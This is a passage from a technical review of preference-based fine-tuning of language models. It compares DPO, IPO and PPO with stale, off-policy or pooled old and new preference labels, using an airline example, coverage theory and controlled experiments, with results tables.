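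Even a tabular policy can fail to match the labels if no single reward explains them. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) call the independence from sampling fragile in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* because it relies on Bradley-Terry preferences. Mixing labels from two different standards is one way to lose this independence.

### Pooling two sets of labels

Suppose the airline's old guidelines led labellers to prefer the long answer A to the short answer B 80% of the time, and the new guidelines have cut this to 20%. Three quarters of the labels in the training set are old. The labels carry no dates, so DPO fits the pooled rate:

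$$0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=0.65$$

With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the odds are $(0.65/0.35)^2$, or about 3.4 to 1 for A. Training on the new labels alone would have given $(0.8/0.2)^2$, or 16 to 1 for B. If A and B were the only possible answers, the customer would get A, the long answer, 78% of the time instead of 6%.

| Share of old labels | Pooled preference for A | Odds after DPO |
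|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 16 to 1 for A |
| 75% | 65% | 3.4 to 1 for A |
| 50% | 50% | Even |
| 25% | 35% | 3.4 to 1 for B |
| 10% | 26% | 8.1 to 1 for B |
| 0% | 20% | 16 to 1 for B |

Even if only a tenth of the labels are old, the odds in favour of B halve. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the pooled rate would still be 65% with unlimited data. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the majority preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 65% rate gives odds of almost 500 to 1 for A.

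In practice, old and new labels usually concern different prompts, rather than the same two texts labeled hundreds of times under both sets of guidelines. They conflict because the model generalizes from one set of prompts to the other. The example shows the direction of this effect better than its size, which depends on how far the model generalizes and has to be measured. Old labels that the new guidelines would confirm, such as those about correct fare rules, do no damage, because pooling them with new labels leaves the preference rate unchanged.

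Pooling old and new labels can produce a dataset that no single Bradley-Terry reward fits, even if each group of labellers fits the model perfectly. Suppose a third answer, C, is shorter still, and the old labellers prefer A to B and B to C at 80% each. Bradley-Terry then implies that they prefer A to C 94% of the time. If the new labellers have the reverse preferences, the pooled rates are 65%, 65% and 72%. But a single Bradley-Terry reward that gives 65% for each of the first two comparisons has to give about 78% for the third.

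DPO can now no longer fit every pair exactly, and the policy it learns depends on how often each pair occurs. If nearly all the stored comparisons are between neighbours (A with B, B with C), the policy favours A over C by about 12 to 1. If nearly all are between A and C, the odds are about 7 to 1. So once the labels conflict, the result again depends on who wrote the responses, even with unlimited data.

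Reward models have the same problem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the compared responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this failure from the limits of a particular policy class. A larger language model might overcome those limits, but it can't make one score fit contradictory preferences.

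Under IPO, the source of the responses can change which response ranks highest. Chen and colleagues use the fact that IPO raises a response's probability according to its average win rate against the responses in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If last year's model wrote almost nothing but C, then B's average win rate is close to 90% and A's is close to 60%. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, IPO will rank B above A, although people usually prefer A to either alternative.

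### An old target in the reference model

Deleting the old pairs doesn't necessarily remove the old target, because it can survive in the reference model. Suppose round one optimizes the old reward $r_{\mathrm{old}}$ exactly. By the closed-form solution given earlier, for each prompt the result is

$$\pi_1(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{old}}(y)/\beta\big)$$

If the developer makes $\pi_1$ the reference model for round two and trains only on the new reward, the same formula gives

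$$\pi_2(y)\propto\pi_1(y)\exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{new}}(y)/\beta\big)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\mathrm{old}}(y)+r_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The rewards from the two rounds add, so if they are equal and opposite, they cancel and $\pi_2$ is the original model. In the airline's case, round one moves the odds for the long answer from even to 16 to 1. Round two multiplies those odds by one sixteenth, which makes them even again, even though round two used no old labels.

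The developer can avoid this by returning to the original reference model. Round two then gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r_{\mathrm{new}}(y)/\beta)$, up to normalization, and the short answer is favored 16 to 1. Training can still start from last year's weights, as in Dong and colleagues' recipe, as long as the penalty compares the policy with the original model. But the new data must then cover everything the airline wants, including the parts of the old standard it still endorses.

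The calculation assumes exact optimization and the same $\beta$ in both rounds. If round two stops early, more of the old preference is likely to remain. If round two uses $\beta=1$ where round one used 0.5, the new reward gets half the weight and the odds still favor the long answer by 4 to 1. Repeating round two with a moving reference would eventually overturn the old preference but then overshoot. Running it a second time gives the intended 16 to 1 for the short answer, and a third time gives 256 to 1.

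A partial update of the reference falls in between. Chen and colleagues study a reference proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows it. Under the assumptions above, using this rule in DPO multiplies the weight of an old reward by $\alpha$ in every later round. With $\alpha=0.5$, three rounds on the new target reduce the old reward to an eighth of its original weight and raise the new reward to 1.75 times its intended weight.

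*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Kim, Yun and colleagues, describes the same accumulation when the target never changes. After $K$ rounds with the previous policy as reference, the policy has absorbed the reward $K$ times, and it collapses towards the highest-scoring answer as $K$ grows. Besides returning to the original model, they propose subtracting the policy's accumulated implied reward from the new training signal. At full strength, this subtraction would remove an old target just as effectively as a repeated one.

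They tested the idea with REBEL, an algorithm that fits reward differences with the previous policy as reference. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. With a weak version of the subtraction, the score was still rising at round five, when it reached 44.1%. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about one point.

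### Why response age matters when data are limited

With limited data, the developer learns little about responses that the old model rarely wrote. Coverage measures the problem. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the stored responses and $\pi$ is a policy the developer might want, $\mu$ covers $\pi$ with constant $C$ when

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Suppose the new assistant should give a certain short answer half the time, and last year's model gave it once in a thousand. Then $C$ is at least 500, and 10,000 stored responses to that question would contain about ten examples of that answer. $C$ doesn't depend on the age of the responses, so old responses that include the answers the new assistant should often give can cover the target better than a fresh batch from a poor model.

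Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, showed that DPO needs better coverage than reinforcement learning with a reward model. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model, which also wrote the data, produces only two of them. If the right policy gives those two responses 80% and 20%, then a policy that gives them 8% and 2%, and gives the third response 90%, has the same 4 to 1 ratio and therefore the same DPO loss. For the airline, that third response might be a promise of a refund that the fare rules forbid.

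Song and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the implied rewards on the first two responses are almost correct in absolute terms. The small error can still leave some probability for the third response, and because the reference model gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is then infinite. (Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but possibly very large.) Reinforcement learning computes its KL penalty on samples from the current policy, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts producing the third response.

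DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy it might produce, while reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the stored distribution, both methods fall short of the best policy by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but $C$ can be much smaller for reinforcement learning. This advantage requires the reward model's scores to stay within fixed bounds.

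The analysis suggests that fresh responses could help even without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh, unlabelled samples only to compute the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% with DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was also lower, at 49 against 69. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, HyPO scored 30.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 28.4% for DPO.

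HyPO made these gains without changing the stored pairs or their labels, which makes it unusually clear evidence that fresh text helps. It still didn't match PPO's published win rates on the summaries. It would also do little about outdated labels, since it trains on them just as DPO does.

### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of a dataset, while Kim and colleagues examine how it changes when the policy being trained generates the responses to be labeled. Training on each batch of labels moves the policy closer to the target, so its next responses are more like those a good policy would write, and labels on them are more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

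They prove it in a simplified setting, in which a whole response counts as one choice and a labeller follows a fixed Bradley-Terry reward exactly. Policies have the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of numerical features, and $\theta$ holds their weights. Some $\theta^*$ in this family is the target. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the current policy with how much they vary under the target policy. If the policy's parameters are within distance $r_k$ of $\theta^*$ before round $k$, and the round collects $n$ pairs, then with high probability

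$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

leaving out factors for dimension, reward size and confidence. $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target, so it shrinks as the policy improves. A batch must be large enough for the first step to succeed, roughly as large as the initial coverage constant. After that, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

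A learner restricted to pairs from the starting model is limited to the initial coverage throughout training. In the worst case, it needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reduce the error in $\theta$ to $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the initial coverage constant. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ pairs, where $R$ bounds the size of the parameters. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, the restricted learner needs 100,000 pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 4,000. The ignored factors are large, so these figures illustrate the scaling but are a poor guide to any actual training run.

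The offline limit applies to every method that learns only from those pairs. Training a reward model on them and using it to score fresh responses does not escape it. To get the faster rate, the developer needs new labels on the new responses, from a labeller who applies the right standard. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller is inexact, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead. With last year's scorer in that role, better coverage would only bring the airline to the old target sooner. (Their target is fixed, whereas other researchers have proved a regret bound for preferences that drift.)

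Old responses can even be part of the best design. The same paper proposes a hybrid sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training. This distribution gives more weight to prompts and responses whose comparison would most reduce the worst-case uncertainty about rewards. With this sampler, the policy has good enough coverage after one round that it needs only one more, and the number of pairs required no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. But computing the distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and the paper's language-model experiments test ordinary on-policy DPO and reward distillation instead of the hybrid sampler.

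For their summarization experiment, Kim and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B as the policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller in both conditions. On-policy DPO generated and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds, while off-policy DPO made five passes over the pairs from round one. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model improved substantially, while the off-policy model levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. Using the same labeller in both conditions avoids a problem that complicated Guo and colleagues' comparison, where the labeller changed. However, the on-policy model also trained on five times as many different pairs, so its advantage could come from fresher text, more text, or both.

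The gap was smaller on general chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 32.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and reached 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO. With on-policy DPO, it scored 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so it passed the off-policy result in the second round. The off-policy model kept a small lead on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

Fresh sampling can also make training less stable when preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can keep cycling among the three. Chen and colleagues show that weaker updates, more responses from a fixed source and a reference closer to the original model all help it converge. In their simulations, which used preference tables built from human ratings of four responses per prompt, the oscillations grew as the data became more on-policy or the updates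 became stronger. They didn't train language models on these tables, but the result gives some reason to keep old responses in the mixture.

### The case against coverage as the whole explanation

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from the same stored pairs that DPO would use, so scoring fresh responses with it adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and optimization is exact, then training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs give the same policy. This holds regardless of the coverage or the number of pairs.

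They then tested the prediction on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, and it failed. Offline DPO trained on the human preference pairs. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs from the same SFT checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring. Both methods used the same loss, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. Online DPO still beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points, with GPT-4o as judge, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

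Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the coverage paper, accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding an online KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and some methods with no reference model do well on benchmarks. The gap also remained in their own runs, which used the same form of regularization online and offline. Tang and colleagues, in their experiment with shuffled online data, also found a difference that coverage alone does not explain.

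Their alternative resembles Singhal and colleagues' argument for D2PO, that a model needs fewer examples to recognize a good response than to write one. Training against the learned scorer then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. With unlimited data this advantage should disappear, because the pairs would fully determine the policy.

The hypothesis predicts no gain from online training when judging a summary is about as hard as writing one, and Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction. When they limited summaries to two words, a round of online DPO improved on the offline policy by only about one percentage point. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one particular human summary. A scorer would have to know that summary to predict the score, and anyone who knew it could copy it. With those labels,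 online training brought no improvement. Both results fit the hypothesis, but two-word summaries also leave a policy much less room to stray from its data, so the coverage argument might also predict a smaller gap in the first test.

The airline should spend its money differently depending on which explanation is right. If DPO's penalty doesn't apply to text outside the dataset, the airline can keep its old pairs and sample unlabelled responses. If scoring responses is easier to learn than writing them, it should use the old pairs to train a reward model. Under the coverage improvement principle, it should buy new labels on the current model's responses. Of the three options, only this one would also add data that reflects the airline's new standard.

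## Controlled experiments on the age of responses

Guo et al. gave their online and offline models different labellers, so the large wins for online training could have come from the fresh text or from the new judge. A cleaner test keeps the judge's standard fixed and changes only the source or age of the responses. Tang et al. and Tajwar et al. ran tests of this kind in spring 2024 on models that are small by current standards, and others have since tried larger models and longer delays. Because the judge's standard stays the same throughout all of these experiments, they contain no outdated labels and measure only the effect of stale responses.

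### Old and new responses under one judge

Tang and colleagues started with four datasets of human preferences: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels, then used it to replace the human label on every pair. They treated its outputs as ground truth in both training and evaluation.

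The policies had 770 million parameters. The offline policy trained directly on the golden labels. For the online policy, the researchers first trained another 770-million-parameter model, the proxy, to imitate the golden model's verdicts on the stored pairs, and the proxy then judged the policy's fresh responses. Both policies started from the same SFT model and minimized the same loss, IPO, which for one pair is

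$$\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\tfrac12\Big)^2$$

Unlike DPO, IPO aims for a gap of exactly one half between the two implied rewards.

The offline policy therefore learned from relabelled pairs, while the online policy learned from new responses and an imperfect copy of the judge. The offline policy should have performed better if only label quality mattered.

A policy that trains for longer usually moves further from the SFT model, and this distance alone can make a method look better. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. At each distance, they measured how often the golden model preferred a policy's answers to those of a strong fixed opponent, which they had trained online with the golden model as judge.

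Both methods improved at first and then got worse as they overoptimized. At a given KL divergence, the online policy generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The online method did better even though it had only one configuration and 4,000 steps, while the researchers tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for the offline method and trained some of its runs for 20,000 steps.

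### The same pairs in a different order

The online policy had also trained on a wider range of responses, because it kept changing as it generated them. To test whether this explained its advantage, Tang and colleagues saved every batch of 32 pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and used them as an offline dataset to train a new policy.

If the new policy receives the batches in their original order, it makes the same updates as the online run and ends up as the same policy. The researchers confirmed this, with training statistics matching to about 0.1% for most of the run. They then shuffled the batches. The new policy still trained on the same prompts, responses and labels, so its data had the same coverage, but a batch could now arrive thousands of updates before or after the point at which the online policy wrote its responses.

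Training on the shuffled batches closed little of the gap between training on the original offline dataset and training online, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and penalty. Chatbot Arena was probably the exception, because the shuffled data came much closer to the online result there.

A completely random shuffle of 4,000 batches moves each one about 1,300 places on average, and half of them move earlier. A pair from step 3,000 that is used at step 100 isn't stale, but it compares two answers that the policy can't yet write, so pushing their probabilities apart may do little for the answers it does write. A pair used much too late may correct mistakes the policy has stopped making. The experiment therefore measures mismatch between the policy and its data in general, including staleness.

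Milder shuffles reduced performance much less. As the researchers increased the shuffling, performance stayed level for some time before dropping substantially. So fresh responses don't have to come from the latest version of the policy, which is why asynchronous training is possible.

Coverage plays a larger role in two of Tang and colleagues' follow-up experiments. When they replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, training on the shuffled data matched the online results quite well. They also trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, and on two of the three tasks tested, the best result with shuffled data moved closer to the best online result as the policy grew. The gap between online training and training on the original offline data closed more slowly. So the claim that coverage can't explain the gap holds best for small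 policies trained with a contrastive loss, which pushes two responses apart.

### Pairs written by a better model

Shuffling might have hurt only because it moved some of the online policy's poor early responses to the end of training. If so, a dataset of only good responses should work well. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the online policy at step 4,000, when it was winning a large share of its comparisons, had it write both responses to every prompt, and labelled the pairs with the golden model.

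An offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that generated its data. Theory had led the researchers to expect it to outperform that policy. They suspect that the theory's assumption of full support did not hold. A highly trained policy generates only a narrow range of good answers, so its pairs contain few comparisons involving the mediocre answers that an SFT model gives.

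The researchers also tried mixed pairs. Pairing responses from step 800 with responses from step 4,000 worked poorly, despite the clear contrast in quality. Results were better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, but no mixture clearly beat the original dataset on every task. The original responses were already close to the SFT model's own because the researchers had fine-tuned that model on all of them, including the rejected ones.

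Pairs were more useful to the offline method when they resembled what the policy wrote at the start of training than when they resembled what it should write at the end. The comparison with online training is therefore fairly generous to the offline method. If the airline trains a new model on last year's pairs, that model will probably start further from those responses than Tang and colleagues' model did.

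### Ranking well and writing well

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also be used to judge responses, because it gives each one an implied reward. Its reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implied reward. Measuring this on stored pairs takes little compute, because it requires no new responses or judgments.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a policy's reward accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its responses. Offline policies reached a reward accuracy of 60 to 70% on the stored pairs, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, which is no better than guessing, yet wrote better responses. Even among the offline runs alone, reward accuracy and win rate were only weakly related.

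The two methods learn different things because an offline policy trains on the same pairs repeatedly and can learn to rank them, while an online policy starts to generate different responses as soon as it learns to rank its current ones. The offline policies also became much less likely to generate the preferred responses in the dataset, the side effect described earlier for DPO.

If the airline trains on most of its old pairs and tests the model on the rest, a high reward accuracy would show that the model had learned to tell last year's good answers from last year's bad ones, but not that it writes good answers, even by last year's standard.

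The proxy judged responses more accurately than any of the policies, with an accuracy of roughly 70 to 90% on its training data. But its accuracy on the online policy's own responses fell during training as they became less like the stored ones. The online policy still did better, even though it was learning from increasingly unreliable labels. Singhal and colleagues later saw the same decline in accuracy in their fixed reward model.

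### When good responses are rare

Shuffling mixes short delays with long ones. Tajwar and colleagues controlled the delay more directly, using two settings.

- **Batch size, $B$.** The policy writes $B$ responses, and the trainer divides them into mini-batches of a fixed size $M$ and makes one update on each. With $M=64$ and $B=64$, every response is fresh when the trainer uses it. With $B=256$, the policy has changed three times before the trainer reaches the last 64 responses.
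- **Repeated updates, $T$.** The trainer goes through the same responses $T$ times before the policy writes new ones. With $T=8$, every response is at least seven updates old on the final pass.

Increasing either $B$ or $T$ makes the data staler, but only increasing $T$ reuses responses, which reduces the sampling needed.

The researchers then designed three tasks in which only the length of a response matters. They could measure length exactly, so they always knew the true reward, although the policy trained against a reward model learned from preference pairs. With PPO as the training method, they found:

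| Task | Which response the labels prefer | Responses in the stored pairs | Effect of a larger $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Min Length** | The shorter one | Typical of the reference model | Slower learning and longer final responses |
| **Mode Length** | The one closer to the average length | Typical of the reference model | No significant difference |
| **Skew Length** | The shorter one | 95% cut to much shorter lengths | Slower learning, with wider gaps than in Min Length |

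In Mode Length, the reference model already writes many responses of about the right length, so training only has to make them more frequent. In the other two tasks, the best response is extremely short, and the reference model almost never writes one like it. The policy's responses have to get shorter in stages, with each new batch containing some that are a little shorter than before. While the trainer is still working through an old batch, the policy can't learn from these newer, shorter responses.

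The same pattern appeared in a toy problem where the policy chose ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the researchers supplied the true reward for each sequence. Larger batches slowed learning much more when the best sequences were unlikely under the reference policy than when they were common. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain this, because the experiment didn't use one. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, larger batches also led to lower rewards for both algorithms tested.

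Min Length is close to the airline's problem, since the model writes long answers and management wants short ones. A change of target will often create this kind of mismatch, because training has made the old model likely to write what the old target favoured. If the result carries over, stale responses do the most harm when labels are also most likely to be outdated, so the two effects are even harder to separate in practice.

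Tajwar and colleagues note that fresh sampling helps only if the stored preference data covers more than the reference model's usual responses, since otherwise the reward model has no basis for scoring unusual ones. If none of the airline's old pairs includes a short answer, its reward model may score today's short answers inaccurately.

Fresh sampling was sometimes faster overall. In Min Length, on-policy DPO reached an average length of 1.0 in 0.4 hours, while offline DPO took 1.3 hours to do the same. In Skew Length, offline DPO stopped improving after about seven minutes, at an average length of 11.8 (though this varied a lot between runs), while on-policy DPO reached zero in 0.4 hours. Both tasks involve very short responses and a reward that is trivial to learn. Sampling would take a larger share of the time with long answers and a slow judge.

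### Why PPO could reuse its samples

The choice of algorithm mattered more with repeated updates. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Tajwar and colleagues also tested best-of-N, which samples several responses, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the policy to imitate it. Best-of-N did better with two passes than with one, but many passes made it worse.

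PPO keeps track of how far the policy has moved since it wrote a response, using the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version that wrote $y$. (In practice, PPO usually calculates this for each token.) If an update has already made a well-scored response, say, 30% more likely, the ratio is 1.3. That is outside the usual limit of about 1.2, so PPO stops pushing the response up. Later passes can therefore do only limited damage.

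Best-of-N has no such limit. Each pass trains the policy to imitate the same selected responses again. Because an older version of the policy wrote them, this also pulls the policy back towards that version and makes it less likely to explore new responses, such as the even shorter ones needed in Min Length.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. PPO normally applies the same limit when it works through one large batch, but larger batches still slowed PPO down in Min Length. It is also unclear how much of the explanation applies to DPO with stored pairs, because the standard DPO loss has no such ratio and can't limit updates from stale pairs in the same way.

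### Longer delays and larger models

Asynchronous training gave researchers a practical reason to measure delay more carefully. Software designed for generating text does so much faster than software designed for training, 12 times faster in one test with a 7-billion-parameter model. Running the two on separate machines therefore saves time but makes the responses slightly stale. Lambert adds that one very long answer can hold up a whole batch if the two have to take turns, and that updating the generating machines less often would make it easier to train across several data centres.

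Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested how much delay preference training could tolerate. (They later published the work as *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*.) The task was again summarizing Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model relabelled the stored pairs and judged the results, while a smaller reward model, trained on those pairs and then held fixed, scored the policy's responses. In each round, the policy wrote enough responses for $N$ updates, with $N$ between 1 and 64. Since training lasted 256 updates, a policy with $N=64$ wrote new summaries only four times.

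With a 410-million-parameter policy and PPO, win rates fell as $N$ increased, though $N=2$ was almost as good as $N=1$. Stale data seemed mainly to slow training. At a given distance from the SFT model, policies trained with different values of $N$ had similar win rates, but those trained on staler data hadn't moved as far from it. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found offline training worse even at equal KL divergence. The offline responses in their experiment were never refreshed, and the loss was different, so both findings could be correct.

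The loss made a large difference. PPO was the best method with fresh data, but online DPO was much more robust to delay, and only online DPO learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. To check whether this was because online DPO samples two responses per prompt, the researchers also trained a policy to imitate the better of two samples. That method was not robust to delay, so they think online DPO benefits from comparing a chosen response with a rejected one. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that imitating the better response made the order of the data less important, and neither group tested why the results differ.

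Larger policies were also less affected by stale data. At 410 million parameters, several of the online DPO runs with stale data ended far from the best result, but at 2.8 billion, even the run with $N=64$ was fairly close to it. Making the reward model larger did not have this effect.

When Noukhovitch and colleagues actually trained models asynchronously, they limited the delay to one update. They report that a 2.8-billion-parameter model matched the win rate of ordinary training in about 25% less time. Training Llama 3.1 8B as a general chatbot was about 40% faster, with equal performance according to GPT-4. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics was about 70% faster, with no loss of accuracy.

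Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied more of the range between offline and online training in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In their semi-online method, the machines that generate responses receive the latest policy only once every $S$ updates. They tested it on mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, and on general instructions, where a fixed reward model scores the response. The semi-online and online methods all strongly outperformed offline training.

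Learnopoly's *New Meta and Nyu Boost Method of LLM alignment using semi-online learning*, a summary of the paper, reports some of the scores. On Math500, a set of 500 problems, offline DPO got 53.7% right, online DPO got 58.7%, and semi-online DPO with $S=100$ got 58.9%, so refreshing the policy every hundred updates worked as well as refreshing it constantly. On the NuminaMath test, offline DPO scored 36.4% and semi-online DPO with $S=10$ scored 39.4%. These results suggest that occasional sampling provides most of the benefit of fresh responses, at least in mathematics.

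### Delay in reinforcement learning with verified answers

Most of the 2026 work on delay concerns reasoning models, which train on problems whose answers a program can check. It often uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Labels can hardly become outdated in this setting, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct, but the work explains how training fails when delays are long.

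Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the failures to the weights $w_i$ that correct for stale text, which are the same ratios that PPO limits. After a long delay, most weights are small and a few are enormous, so a handful of responses determine the whole update. The standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

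If 100 responses all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100. If one of them has a weight of 100 instead, the effective sample size falls to about 4, and the update is almost as noisy as if the batch had only four responses. Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted noisy gradients. They make smaller updates when it falls and use a baseline chosen to reduce the noise. They report that training then remained stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

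Other results are more favorable to old samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a simple off-policy method that matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code with far fewer samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids staleness altogether with a system that generates text and trains at the same time but never updates the policy on text from an older version.

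### How much delay is too much

The table below lists the experiments by the longest delay between writing a response and training on it. Some delays follow from the batch settings. Unless otherwise noted, the comparison is with the freshest run in the same experiment.

| Experiment | Delay, in updates | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, asynchronous training, up to 8B parameters | 1 | None found, and training was faster |
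| Noukhovitch and colleagues, PPO, 410M | Up to 1 | Very small |
| Tajwar and colleagues, PPO, Min Length | Up to 3 | Slower learning, longer responses |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, PPO, 410M | Up to 63 | Severe |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, online DPO, 2.8B | Up to 63 | Small |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online DPO, Math500 | Up to about 100 | None (58.9% against 58.7%) |
| Huang and colleagues, with their correction | Up to 128 | Training reported as stable |
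| Tang and colleagues, shuffled online data, 770M | About 1,300 on average, early or late | Most of the online advantage, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO, Math500 | Never refreshed | 5 points |

There is no single threshold at which the age of responses starts to matter. A delay of three updates slowed PPO down when the task called for very unusual responses, while a delay of about a hundred made no difference to DPO on mathematics problems. Part of the reason is that the same number of updates can be a very different share of training. A delay of 63 updates covers a quarter of training in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiment but less than 2% of a 4,000-step run like Tang and colleagues'. How far the policy has moved in the meantime matters more, and that depends on the learning rate, the loss and the task.

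The airline can't count updates because its stored responses came from a different model. It could instead compare the probability its new model assigns to those responses with the probability it assigns to its own, much as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-2 Large. If the stored responses are far less likely, these experiments suggest that offline training on them will help less than sampling new ones. But a small difference wouldn't make the old pairs safe to reuse, because their labels could still be outdated.

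## Benchmark comparisons on open models

Researchers who don't sample fresh responses usually use a public dataset of responses from other models, most often UltraFeedback. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of language models that differ widely in ability. Several groups have used chat benchmarks to compare training open models on such datasets with training them on their own responses. Which data work better depends on the model, and for one model this changed between the first and second rounds of training.

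### Two rounds of training in every order

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three open models with DPO for two rounds, trying every order of off-policy and on-policy data. Meta had already tuned the first model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on human preferences. The second, Zephyr-7B, had received only supervised fine-tuning. The third, Phi-2, is a pre-trained model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers first fine-tuned on the same chat data as Zephyr.

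The off-policy pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback that matches the response GPT-4 scored highest with one of the other three, chosen at random. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy generated two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, then labelled the on-policy pairs and relabelled the off-policy ones, replacing GPT-4's labels so that both sets followed the same standard.

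The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, with GPT-4's answers as the competitor and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | None | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
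| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback in the first round, and its own responses were also better in the second round, whichever data came first. Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback in the first round (12.7 points) than from its own responses (5.6 points). But once Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, its own responses added another 12.5 points, while a second round of UltraFeedback added only 3. When Zephyr started with its own responses, neither kind of second round made up for the weaker start.

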